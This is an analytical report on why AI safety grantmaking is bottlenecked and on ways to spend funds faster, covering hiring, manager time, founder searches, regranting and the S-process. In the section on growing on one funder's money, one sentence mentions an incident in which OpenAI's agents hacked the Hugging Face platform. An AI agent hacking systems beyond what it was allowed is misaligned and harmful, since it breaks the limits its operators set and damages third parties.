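When a funder ends a hiring round with unfilled posts, it has usually rejected people who applied for them. In the 2023 session, Eli Rose, who worked on capacity building at Open Philanthropy, said that if the best one to three candidates hadn't applied in the rounds he knew, his team would probably have hired nobody. Some rounds did end without a hire. A colleague who had run about four rounds reported much the same.

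These accounts show a shortage of people who met Open Philanthropy's standard, but not whether the candidates who fell just short would have made good grants, because they never got the chance. Rose guessed, without much confidence, that the standard had been somewhat too high. He thought uncertainty about strategy had raised it, since a team that doesn't know what it will be doing next year wants people who can do many things.

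Berger also concluded that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly for its catastrophic risk work, where grants grew more than sevenfold from 2019 to 2022 while programme staff only doubled. Mendel's team expected to lower its hiring standard slightly in 2025, but feared that lowering it a lot would do diffuse, long-term harm. Mendel conceded that this might be the wrong trade-off.

The case for a lower hiring standard depends on what the extra people would do. A less experienced hire could probably help with a queue of decent proposals from known groups, but would be less useful in an area where nobody has proposed anything good. Peter Favaloro, who was building up Open Philanthropy's technical grantmaking, agreed that difficulty hiring had held back grants. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few that were both excellent and ready to fund. Active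 grantmaking therefore requires stronger hires as well as more of them.

Funders can divide the work so that each person needs fewer skills. On large grants, Mendel often judges the research while a generalist checks things like whether the organisation has a healthy board. A funder could also test whether its hiring standard is too high by hiring a few people who narrowly missed it, giving them small budgets for a year and seeing whether their grants are about as good as those of other new staff.

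### Recent graduates or experienced staff?

Scott Alexander asked Hazell why charities couldn't hire more of the bright young people who want to work for them. Hazell replied that Coefficient had little trouble getting such people to apply, but that it found fewer candidates with perhaps six or more years of experience who could manage others, set strategy and build teams.

Alexander inferred from this that grantmakers in general needed such experience, and he complained in May 2026 that the job advertisements should say so. Otherwise, he argued, organisations plead for staff and then reject thousands of capable people who put great effort into applying. For this reason, he had stopped urging friends to answer such appeals.

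In his reply under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser partly disagreed with Hazell. He said some senior and specialist roles require years of work, but generalist roles often suit people straight out of university. He named four such hires on his team, including Hazell, and said all four had moved large sums and helped set the team's strategy within 18 months. But he said he could hire only so many early-career people before he needed more experienced managers to take them on.

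Hazell described a shortage of people who could lead, and Muehlhauser's point about managers explains why that shortage also limits junior hiring, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. Alexander's complaint still has some merit. Another reader noted that all four of Muehlhauser's examples had gone to Harvard or Oxford, and wanted applicants to know this when judging their own chances.

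In its job advertisement, Coefficient Giving encourages people to apply even if they are unsure that they qualify. It argues that CVs are a poor guide to who will be good at the job, so a narrower appeal might put off some of the people it wants. But a wide appeal also means more rejections, after a process that Coefficient Giving calls unusually demanding. It pays candidates for work tests, and in 2023 it offered to tell them how many others remained at their stage. Publishing how many people applied, took a test and got an offer in earlier rounds would help people decide whether to apply.

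### How many new staff a manager can take on

Managers have to supervise new grantmakers and review their grants. A grantmaker explains in the discussion of *$500M+/year in GCR spending* that grants can wait a long time because the senior people who must approve them have so little time. A team that hires only junior staff may therefore investigate more grants without approving many more.

Suppose a manager has 600 hours a year for supervision and review. A new hire needs four hours of supervision a week for six months and two hours a week after that, or 156 hours in the first year. If the hire completes 12 grants and the manager spends four hours reviewing each, that adds 48 hours, for a total of 204. The manager therefore has time for two new hires but not quite three.

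A hire still takes up 184 hours of the manager's time in the second year. Supervision falls to 104 hours, but reviewing the 20 grants the hire now completes takes another 80. The manager can free up much more time only by spending less on each review or letting experienced staff approve some grants themselves.

Berger worried in early 2024 that new hires would be too junior on average, and planned to recruit more senior people and prepare existing staff for bigger roles. The problem remained in late 2025, when Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* (2025) described leadership capacity as an increasingly important constraint. Rosenfeld and maura (2025) announced in *Open Phil's GCR team is growing* that the funder was looking for several chiefs of staff, who would take over projects, meetings and some management from team leaders. Even if they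 investigated few grants themselves, they might raise spending by giving leaders more time to approve grants.

### When a new hire pays back the time

Recruitment takes a lot of work. A work test can take a candidate five hours, and grading all the tests in a round can take staff a week, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026). Staff also read every application themselves. Coefficient says it would sometimes rather lose a candidate who can't wait than hire without good information.

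The next table extends the illustration. Existing grantmakers spend 200 hours on a hiring round, or 50 hours per hire if the round produces four hires and 200 if it produces one. A fully trained grantmaker has 300 hours for grants each quarter. A new hire manages 25% of that in the first quarter, 50% in the second, 75% in the third and all of it in the fourth. The last two columns show the running total of hours gained per hire, after subtracting time spent on recruitment and supervision.

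| Period | Hours the hire spends on grants | Hours of supervision | Running total, four hires | Running total, one hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joining | 0 | 0 | −50 | −200 |
| First quarter | 75 | 52 | −27 | −177 |
| Second quarter | 150 | 52 | 71 | −79 |
| Third quarter | 225 | 26 | 270 | 120 |
| Fourth quarter | 300 | 26 | 544 | 394 |

The hire makes up for the time spent on recruitment in the second quarter if the round was successful, and in the third if it produced only one person. Someone who stays for two and a half years, as Hazell did, adds nearly 2,200 hours in the better case. Recruitment would still be worthwhile if it took twice as long.

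The team gains less from hiring if people leave early, and it loses 79 hours if a lone hire quits after six months. Part-time evaluators need as much vetting but may provide only a quarter of the hours. The table also counts every hour equally, although taking an hour from an overworked manager can delay several people's grants. And it assumes that the new hire has good judgement, which the long selection process is meant to establish.

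Spending takes longer to rise than the table suggests. Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that applicants often waited two to three months for a decision, but it listed the first jobs in that year's hiring round on 29 September and was still finishing the round six months later, on 27 March. New staff may then have to give notice or get a visa, and an ordinary grant takes another two to four months from investigation to payment. A funder that opens a round today might therefore wait eight months to a year for the first payments on a new hire's own grants.

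Spending could even fall slightly during those months, because existing grantmakers are interviewing candidates and training colleagues instead of investigating grants. For the spring 2026 round, a decision two to three months after the 24 May deadline would have come in late July or August. Even someone who started in September would have been unlikely to get many grants paid by the end of the year, so Coefficient's existing staff had to handle most of the roughly $1 billion it expected to give in 2026.

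The delay also makes it risky to wait until a new donor appears before hiring, because the money will then go unspent for most of a year. Hiring in advance may leave staff underused for a while. One of Hazell's readers argued that funders should have so many capable grantmakers that some occasionally have too little money to allocate. That would be wasteful for a funder with a stable budget, but it makes more sense for one that expects its budget to grow quickly.

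### Training more grantmakers

80,000 Hours estimates that the field will need dozens of new grantmakers even if annual giving only doubles from its 2026 level. It also says there is no well-developed route into the job. Most people have to learn about AI safety in another role and then persuade a funder that they can judge projects.

The guide lists two programmes that offer some preparation. Ambitious Impact, a charity that trains people to start new charities, runs a course on philanthropy that covers grantmaking and advising wealthy donors. The Astra Fellowship, run by the AI safety research centre Constellation, has included strategy and governance projects linked to grantmaking. In mid-2026, Kim was developing a course called AI Safety Grantmaking Fundamentals for BlueDot, an organisation that teaches people about AI risks, and was recruiting working grantmakers to help with the curriculum.

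A course can teach many people at once with little extra work from funders. It could explain how to read a budget, question a referee or write a request for proposals, but it can't easily show how a funder reached its decisions, because the reasoning is usually in confidential memos. Aspiring grantmakers therefore have much less to learn from than aspiring policy researchers, who can study and imitate published papers.

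The main argument for a grantmaking fellowship is that it would train candidates as well as assess them, while a work test only measures what they can already do. Fellows would work beside experienced grantmakers for a few months, read internal memos and help with real investigations. The funder would see how they think over many decisions, and the fellows would learn even if they didn't get a job.

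A fellowship would, however, need mentoring from senior staff who are already short of time. Suppose ten fellows each receive three hours of mentoring a week for 12 weeks, and three of them become grantmakers. The mentoring takes 360 hours, or 120 per hire. If each hire then starts a quarter ahead of an ordinary recruit in the table, each spends 225 more hours on grants in their first year. That exceeds the mentoring time, but the gain comes only after the mentoring is done. If just one of the ten becomes a grantmaker, the 225 hours gained in that year are fewer than the 360 spent on mentoring.

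Funders could also recruit experienced grantmakers from other fields. These people already know how to weigh uncertain evidence, manage a set of grants and turn applicants down, so they would mainly need to learn about AI safety. Training them should be quicker than training someone from scratch. They would probably be most useful at first on renewals and incoming proposals, since designing a new project requires deeper knowledge of what the field lacks.

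## How much money organisations can use, and how new ones are created

Grantees have many of the same hiring problems as funders. In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund gave only $50,000 to Ought, a nonprofit trying to put AI safety ideas into practice. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the fund's managers liked the team and its approach but understood that Ought lacked people to hire more than it lacked money. Much of a larger grant would probably have gone unspent until Ought found someone to hire.

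### What holds back a growing organisation

Recruiting is often the slowest part of growth. A group may search for months for someone who can lead a research project, and the best candidates can often earn far more at an AI company. Each new researcher also needs someone to discuss ideas with them and check their work. If the founder supervises everyone, the group has to find or train managers before it can double in size.

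New staff also need something worthwhile to work on. Berger recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the field at first lacked both talent and a clear idea of what to do. By early 2025, more capable AI models had made safety experiments easier, and Coefficient concluded that a lack of useful research directions was no longer a main constraint. Its technical team published a detailed RFP and made over 200 grants in 2025. They were worth $157 million, more than three times the $46 million it had given the year before. The field could use more money partly because the research had become easier to do, but the team's headcount also tripled over roughly the same period, so the new research directions don't explain all of the increase.

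Compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, is the main thing a technical group can buy quickly without hiring anyone. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to consider larger compute budgets and higher salaries. But extra compute only helps a group with experiments that need it, and a policy group may have hardly any use for it.

Offices and legal work cost less but still take time. In a small organisation, the founder often has to find a larger building, sponsor visas and set up payroll.

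### A group of 20 people

Suppose a research group has 20 staff and costs $5 million a year, or $250,000 per person. It can grow by half each year and still hire only people it wants. A donor then raises its income to $20 million a year. The table shows how much the group could use, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Staff | Money it can use | Left over from $20 million | Total savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
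| Before the gift | 20 | 5.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 30 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 45 | 11.3 | 8.8 | 21.3 |
| 3 | 68 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 24.4 |
| 4 | 101 | 25.3 | −5.3 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 152 | 38.0 | −18.0 | 1.1 |

Almost two-thirds of the money goes unspent in the first year. The group can spend nearly all of it by the end of the fifth year, which may be soon enough for a donor with long timelines but not for one who expects transformative AI in three years.

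To spend the $20 million in the first year at the same cost per person, the group would need 80 staff, so it would have to hire 60 people instead of ten. If each hire took 60 hours of interviews and training, existing staff would spend 3,600 hours on them, or two years of one person's full-time work. With one manager for every six people, the group would need about 13 managers, and most of them would have to be new too.

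The group could also spend more on each person. With 30 staff, raising everyone's pay by $100,000 would cost $3 million, and the remaining $9.5 million could go on compute. Spending that much on compute might be reasonable for a laboratory that runs large experiments. The pay rise is harder to justify if it mostly attracts people from other safety groups, which then have to raise their own pay.

How much an organisation can use also depends on when it starts to grow. If the group waited a year before expanding, it could use $11.3 million in the third year instead of $16.9 million. Coefficient Giving values money now above the same amount in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. It gives this as a reason to spend more before new donors arrive.

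### How fast organisations have grown

MATS is the best-documented case of growth from a small start. It had no permanent full-time staff for its first cohort and a few dozen by March 2026. Its cohorts grew from five fellows to around 100, an average of about 53% a year even if the first cohort started as early as 2019, the year of the first grant. The number of people trained each year grew faster, because MATS now runs more than one cohort a year.

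Its main funder gave the money in stages. The table lists some of these grants, using records from Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* and Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*, which reproduces the funder's description of an earlier grant.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $250,000 | The student project that became MATS |
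| After April 2022 | $1.54 million | Third cohort |
| After June 2023 | $2.64 million | General support for the programme |
| May 2024 | $2.38 million | Sixth and seventh programmes |
| 2025 | $2.32 million | Research costs of the winter 2024–25 cohort |

The list shows that a programme can go through many rounds of funding as it grows large, and each round can require another investigation. The list is incomplete, so it doesn't show how quickly the whole budget grew.

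MATS accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, so it has plenty of people who want to join. To expand, it must either add mentors and staff or accept applicants it now rejects. It reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security, but this figure doesn't show how many would have found such jobs anyway.

Other organisations began to expand quickly in 2026. According to Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, is roughly tripling its capacity with a grant of $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year, up from less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four years. If the tripling takes all three years, Epoch will grow by 44% a year, close to the rate in the example. Redwood Research is due to get more than $70 million over two years, or about $35 million a year.

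A few new organisations have started with far more money than MATS had. Coefficient approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Irving's reputation probably lets him recruit senior people much faster than a group of students could. But these commitments are recent, and the organisations haven't had time to spend most of the money. Funders also tend to publicise successful expansions, and have less reason to describe an organisation that doubled its staff and then had to let people go.

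### Growing on one funder's money

The Long-Term Future Fund made its 2019 grant to Ought partly to help Ought depend less on the two sources that supplied almost all its money.

Depending on one donor becomes more dangerous as an organisation grows. If the group in the example had 68 staff and lost a donor who supplied 80% of its budget, the remaining money would pay for only about 14 people. Long grants and savings reduce this risk. The $24.4 million the group had left unspent by the end of the third year would pay all 68 staff for about 17 months.

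A second donor may provide less protection than it seems to. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI. New donors from AI companies would be exposed to the same risk. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value or revenue, perhaps 80%, within two years. One person he consulted would have guessed more than 10%. After such a crash, several funders might cut their grants at once. Another commenter thought this might not matter much, because safety funding could be worth far less if AI progress had stalled.

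Redwood has another reason to want varied funding. Its chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Stan points out that the next wave of donations to the field depends on AI companies' stock market listings. A group that investigates AI companies would be more clearly independent if its budget didn't rise and fall with their share prices.

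### How grantmakers create a project

If existing organisations can't grow fast enough, funders can try to create new ones. Active grantmaking begins with finding a gap, which means deciding which dangers matter most, finding out who is already working on them and asking what is holding those people back. Hazell learned this by reading and talking to researchers, founders and policy experts. He found that even a funder with a decade of experience had important areas that few of its staff had examined, and that about a week's work on one of them could uncover good opportunities.

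The next step is to turn the gap into a project someone could run. "Technical AI governance", for example, is too broad to build an organisation around. *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* suggests narrowing it to a few questions, such as how a government would enforce a particular rule on the use of computing power. It also describes what the first few months could look like. Muehlhauser's ideas in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* include a credible scorecard for AI companies and more auditors with specialist skills.

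Then the grantmaker looks for a founder. This can mean persuading someone to leave a secure job for an organisation that doesn't exist yet. According to 80,000 Hours, one grantmaker travelled abroad to ask a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run an AI safety organisation, and the researcher agreed. Grantmakers also help founders find board members and co-founders.

Sometimes an existing organisation can take on the project instead. Hazell had noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety and thought the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was well placed to run one, so he suggested the policy fellowship to the institute. It already had staff and a legal structure, so Hazell didn't need to look for a founder.

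Finally, the funder has to cover start-up costs, and delay can be especially harmful at this stage, as it could have been for the two researchers whose seed grant Brewer described. Coefficient Giving later approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman just 12 days after their first conversation. The institute will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. New founders may also need other help. One grantmaker found a performance coach for a first-time chief executive, and another arranged media training for a researcher whose work was attracting journalists.

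A grantmaker can also turn a small application into a new organisation. Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 of compute for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and after several conversations gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to start an ambitious organisation. They founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving that software does what it should. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator accepted Theorem, which then raised money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel reports that both founders think they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. But he was writing to attract applicants for grantmaking jobs, and investors' interest in Theorem doesn't show how much it has done for safety.

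Active grantmaking and expanding existing grantees compete for the same staff time. Berger warned in March 2026 that Coefficient Giving might therefore not increase its AI grants dramatically that year, and said he would accept this because new organisations could absorb more money later. The slow growth he warned of didn't happen, and by September Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.

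### Problems with both methods

Kim argues that passive grantmaking requires too much of applicants, because a successful applicant must both notice what the field lacks and be able to run the project. Someone who is good at only one of these is unlikely to get a grant, even if a suitable partner exists.

She criticises active grantmaking because grantmakers have little time for strategy and mostly recruit from their own networks, which may include nobody suitable. They may also persuade someone to apply, find during the investigation that the person is a poor fit, and have to reject them. That wastes both sides' time and could make the person less willing to try again.

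The staff of the Transformative AI Fund make a different case for open applications in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. They argue that an open call can bring in projects that nobody at the funder had thought of, while a funder that starts with its own list of missing projects will find founders for ideas it already has. The staff expect a meaningful share of their best grants to come from open applications. Berger also worries that funders can come to treat grantees almost as subcontractors and ignore what grantees know about their own work.

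Kim wants other people to take over some of the grantmaker's strategy work. The Institute for Progress pays $1,000 for ideas it publishes and more for full proposals. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, wants to employ people full-time to find neglected problems and plan projects that others could run.

Buying more plans would help if good ideas were the main shortage. But one of Kim's readers, Dawn Drescher, described spending five to eight years pitching ideas in the hope that someone else would carry them out, because Drescher was too busy with other projects. At least some people seem to have ideas and nobody to give them to. A funder that buys more plans without finding more founders may end up with more projects that never start.

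### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind* in September 2026 to find founders beyond its grantmakers' networks. The project includes a public call for people who want to start ambitious AI safety projects, along with talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Applicants can propose their own idea or choose one from Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*, where a grantmaker has endorsed each idea and wants to fund it.

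Tailwind is looking for people who can build a team and make progress when success is hard to measure. Useful backgrounds include machine learning research, security, auditing and running a company, but applicants don't need all of these. Their project must directly reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient advises founders to talk to existing groups first, because some projects would do better as a new team in an organisation that already has the right expertise.

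Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three levels of funding.

| Stage | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Developing an idea and building a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launching and expanding over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | A new organisation with an exceptional team, or growth at one with a strong record |

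Founders can pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries. They can get pre-seed money before setting up a legal entity, and if the work goes well they can apply for more within three months. The funding is open to people outside the United States and to some companies with a public-benefit purpose, although both may have to wait longer.

The process is meant to be fast. Promising candidates submit a proposal, then have a short pitch meeting, and the strongest may go straight to the meeting. But Coefficient doesn't expect to answer every submission, and it may close the call if too many arrive. According to 80,000 Hours, a single RFP can bring in 500 projects, so even a call meant to find scarce founders could produce a long queue.

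As with other founder searches, first-year spending would understate what Tailwind achieves. Suppose it makes 20 one-year pre-seed grants of $1 million each. If half of the projects then receive $10 million each over two years, together they will spend $50 million a year, two and a half times what all 20 spent in the first year. By early December 2026, Coefficient had apparently not published how many people had applied or which projects it had funded.

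### Can grantmakers turn their time into founders?

Muehlhauser thinks dozens of missing projects could start if Coefficient had enough staff to find people to run them. If he is right, a lack of grantmakers is part of the reason for the shortage of projects.

With 15 grantmakers, the invented funder in the first section ran out of projects at $90 million, although its donor would have released $100 million. Suppose it hires five more who only run founder searches, each doing three a year, and each new project can use $2 million. If every search succeeds, the new projects could use $30 million, but spending rises only to the donor's limit of $100 million. If one search in five succeeds, the three new projects use $6 million, and spending rises to $96 million. The value of the extra staff depends heavily on how often searches succeed. Muehlhauser reported "strong success" but gave no numbers.

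The best evidence that extra grantmakers can find more good projects comes from Coefficient's technical team. Mendel reported in late 2025 that the team's headcount and grants had both roughly tripled in a year, while impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If the field had run out of good projects, the new staff should have found mostly weaker ones. This evidence is limited because the team was judging its own grants and AI progress made research easier that year. Many of the new grants also went to researchers who answered a public call, and funding them is much easier than persuading someone to found an organisation.

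The shortage of ready-to-fund projects that Favaloro had noticed earlier is compatible with Mendel's results. Gross originally asked for funding for a $10,000 experiment, so a search for organisations ready to receive $1 million would have missed him. Grantmakers may be able to create good projects even when they can't find many that are ready to fund.

Berger's experience also supports Muehlhauser's view. He writes that many of Coefficient's best grants, which were far above the bar, were possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or helped build the organisation. However, these examples include only the searches that succeeded. If a grantmaker spends three months recruiting a founder who then takes another job, that work doesn't appear in the grant records.

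Some of the work of creating organisations may need money more than grantmakers' time. The Transformative AI Fund's staff acknowledge that they can't produce founders, but they argue that more people would try if it cost them less. Someone who earns $200,000 a year and spends six unpaid months raising money gives up $100,000 before knowing whether the project will happen. The fund plans to make most of its grants for less than $150,000, and its staff say a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot goes ahead. It started with about $1 million, enough for 40 grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000. Someone still has to review each grant, but a quick review takes much less time than a founder search.

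There may also be more potential founders than grantmakers already know. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a two-week programme for people who wanted to found AI safety organisations. The organisers announced it in late 2026, about a week before it began, and had five sign-ups in the first two days, three of them spam. A few days later they had 30 participants and had turned away others they thought were talented. That is a good sign, but joining a two-week programme is a much smaller commitment than leaving a job to run an organisation. The organisers also found that recruiting and vetting people was the hardest part, and grantmakers say they lack time for much the same work.

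The opposing view is that talented people are scarce no matter how many grantmakers look for them. On Tailwind's website, Coefficient itself calls top talent the bottleneck and says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Five more grantmakers might then spend much of their time competing for the same candidates. Some of the founders they recruited would also leave useful jobs at other safety groups, so the field would gain less than the number of new organisations suggests. The field would gain more from founders who don't yet work on safety.

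Hazell thinks founding and expanding very ambitious organisations is probably even more neglected than grantmaking. He thinks the choice might be close for someone who could either start an organisation or take a senior grantmaking job.

Muehlhauser's claim is most convincing when a capable person is already close to starting something. Gross and Agrawal needed encouragement and $1 million, and the two researchers leaving an AI lab needed a quick answer. The claim is harder to believe when grantmakers must find dozens of founders for projects nobody has offered to run, at least at the rate in the example. Tailwind could provide better evidence if Coefficient recorded how many hours its staff spent on each new founder, what the founders would otherwise have done, and how many of their organisations were worth funding again two years later.

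## Regranting and other ways to spread funding decisions among more people

Funders that can't hire enough grantmakers can let people outside their staff choose some grants. Researchers and founders often know of projects that a grantmaker would take weeks to find, and some who would never take the job full-time will spend a few hours a week on grants. If 50 people each spend three hours a week on grants for 50 weeks, they add 7,500 hours a year, about as many as six full-time grantmakers provide in the earlier illustration. But those hours would otherwise go to research and other useful work, and someone still has to check the choices and pay the grants.

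### The Future Fund's regranting trial

The Future Fund, part of FTX's charitable foundation, ran the largest experiment of this kind in 2022. It set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial, which started with 20 regrantors in late February and expanded to more than 100 in early April. Budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars per regrantor, and most were near the lower end. At least 50 other people became "grant recommenders", who had no budget but could send in suggestions on a short form. The fund assigned places partly at random.

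Staff checked each grant a regrantor proposed, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually decided within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported the projects they had started. It also gave new money to regrantors whose grants it liked.

Future Fund (2022) published results up to mid-June for regranting and the two other methods it was trying. The results cover all of its causes, and some of the "grants" were investments.

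| Method | Grants | Total | Average grant | Grants for AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 60, worth $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 | 15, worth $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 1, worth $5 million |

Regrantors made most of the fund's AI grants and directed over half of its AI money. The open call had drawn more than 1,700 applications, and staff spent over twice as much time on it per dollar granted as on regranting. They expected regranting to take even less of their time per dollar in the future, since much of the work had gone into setting it up. This comparison excludes the regrantors' own hours. Grants chosen by staff were the largest by far, but the fund doubted that it could make many more of them.

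Most of the regrants went to projects the fund would not otherwise have known about. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose it over a job at a law firm.

Staff also thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion any special weight. So for most of the money, regrantors contributed by finding the project. For the other 20%, about $6 million, the fund relied on regrantors' judgement, which its staff might not have shared.

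A few big grants accounted for most of the total, much as they do at Coefficient. Eleven regrants of $500,000 or more came to $23 million, and 110 below $50,000 came to $2 million. One of the largest, $5 million, went to Ought, which in 2019 had too few people to use much more than $50,000.

Over half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June. Having a budget evidently doesn't give busy people the time or desire to look for projects. Some of the others had spent everything and received more, so the fund depended on a much smaller group than the full list of regrantors. About 40% of the way through the trial, regrantors had used less than a third of the money set aside. FTX collapsed in November 2022, soon after the trial was due to end.

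### Manifund's public budgets

Manifund has run a much smaller regranting programme since 2023. It publishes who gave each grant, how much they gave and often why. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had directed $5.1 million to 201 projects through 331 grants by mid-2026.

| Period | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | 185 | $3.1 million | $17,000 |
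| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 146 | $2.0 million | $14,000 |

Many of the grants are tiny. Ryan Kidd, who made the most grants in the latest cycle, gave $500 towards one person's conference travel and $600 to help another present a poster. Few central funders would think requests this small worth investigating. Larger organisations also use the platform. Forethought, which studies how the world could handle superintelligent AI, raised $365,000 from five regrantors.

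In the latest cycle, regrantors spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. They could probably have given away more if Manifund had given them more, so money seems to have limited them more than investigation time did. But regrantors can spend their budgets without finding the projects they hoped for. Marius Hobbhahn gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and an event venue. He said he had wanted to use his budget for individuals studying scheming, the danger that an AI system secretly pursues its own aims.

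The public explanations also show why a project might need a regrantor. Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people blogging about AI because he thought existing funders had overlooked it. He was ruling out adverse selection, the risk that a project still needs money because better-informed funders have turned it down. A regrantor who spends an hour or two on a grant may not learn of such a rejection. Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000 partly because she thought it had a harder time raising money from the usual funders, and she disclosed that her employer was working with it. People who know a project well often have ties to it, and Manifund's readers can at least see the ties that regrantors declare.

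Manifund's record shows where the money went, which is easier to publish than what it achieved. Comparing each regrantor's stated reasons for their 2023 grants with the results would give funders a much better idea of whom to trust with larger budgets.

### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more formal method called the S-process ("simulation process"). Temporary recommenders read the applications and estimate how much good the first dollar to each group would do and how quickly that value falls as the group gets more money. They then discuss and revise their estimates. Jaan Tallinn, the donor, makes similar estimates of the value of deferring to each recommender. Software then calculates how much each group should get, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

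In a simplified example, two recommenders, Maya and Tom, can each direct $300,000. They take turns assigning $100,000 to whichever group they value most at that point. The table shows how much good each of them thinks each successive $100,000 would do.

| Recommender and group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya: research lab | 16 | 14 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Maya: policy institute | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
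| Tom: research lab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom: policy institute | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

Maya gives her first $100,000 to the lab, because she values that grant at 16 and the same grant to the institute at 12. Tom chooses the institute. On her second turn, Maya picks the lab again, because a second $100,000 is worth 14 to her at the lab and 11 at the institute. Tom picks the institute again. By Maya's third turn, another $100,000 is worth 6 to her at the lab and 10 at the institute, so she switches to the institute. Tom gives his last $100,000 to the institute too. The lab ends up with $200,000 and the institute with $400,000.

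If the fund averaged the scores, the lab would get nothing, because its first $100,000 would score 8 and the institute's sixth would score 8.5. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the S-process favours groups that at least one recommender is excited about over groups that everyone mildly likes. This helps unusual projects, but it also lets one enthusiast get money for a project that everyone else has good reason to doubt.

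Twelve recommenders took part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant round. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants ranging from about $16,000 to $2 million and totaling $34.3 million, an average of $2.9 million per recommender. About $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

The fund had expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million. About $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give, but the remaining $24.6 million exceeds the estimate. The result fits Hazell's guess that donors give more when capable people bring them good opportunities, although the fund doesn't explain why the total rose.

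The choice of recommenders made a large difference. The fund divided them into a main group of six and two groups of three, one focused on fairness and one on freedom. It expected each smaller group to direct $2 million to $4 million, but the freedom group directed $14 million and the fairness group $1.8 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, got $1.56 million through the freedom group and $46,000 through the main one. All of MATS's $289,000 came through the main group. Recommenders may direct little money to an organization they think well of if someone else has already funded its needs. The fund also added a simulated thirteenth recommender, which used the average of everyone's scores and directed another $3.6 million.

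The process is slow. Applications for the 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its recommendations in September. Speculation grants make up for some of the delay, since most approved groups receive the money within a month. In 2025, groups had already received $6.2 million of the recommended money through these grants. Over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant, so the people who approve these grants have a large say in which projects the recommenders see.

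The recommenders also change from round to round. That brings in new opinions, but a group that did well last year has to persuade different people this year, and what the previous recommenders learned about it may be lost.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka's team at Lightcone Infrastructure helped build the S-process software. In July 2026 he launched a platform that offers a similar process to any donor likely to give at least $50,000 in a round (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Evaluators rank the projects they would fund. Donors can back projects directly, or rank the evaluators and let them decide. Donors can read the applications and most of the evaluations before committing money.

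When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose one donor is giving $6 million and another $2 million, and both want a project to have $100,000. The first pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. If the second donor thinks the project should have $150,000, they pay the extra $50,000 alone. The rule addresses a problem described in Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, which is that charitable donors have a reason to wait for others to pay first so they can spend their own money on things that only they care about.

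The platform also saves donors time. Habryka estimates that a donor who brings their own evaluator could finish a round in two or three hours. A donor who has to decide which evaluators to trust should allow about ten, and one who wants to choose projects directly should allow about 50. Evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and 20 to 30 in each later round.

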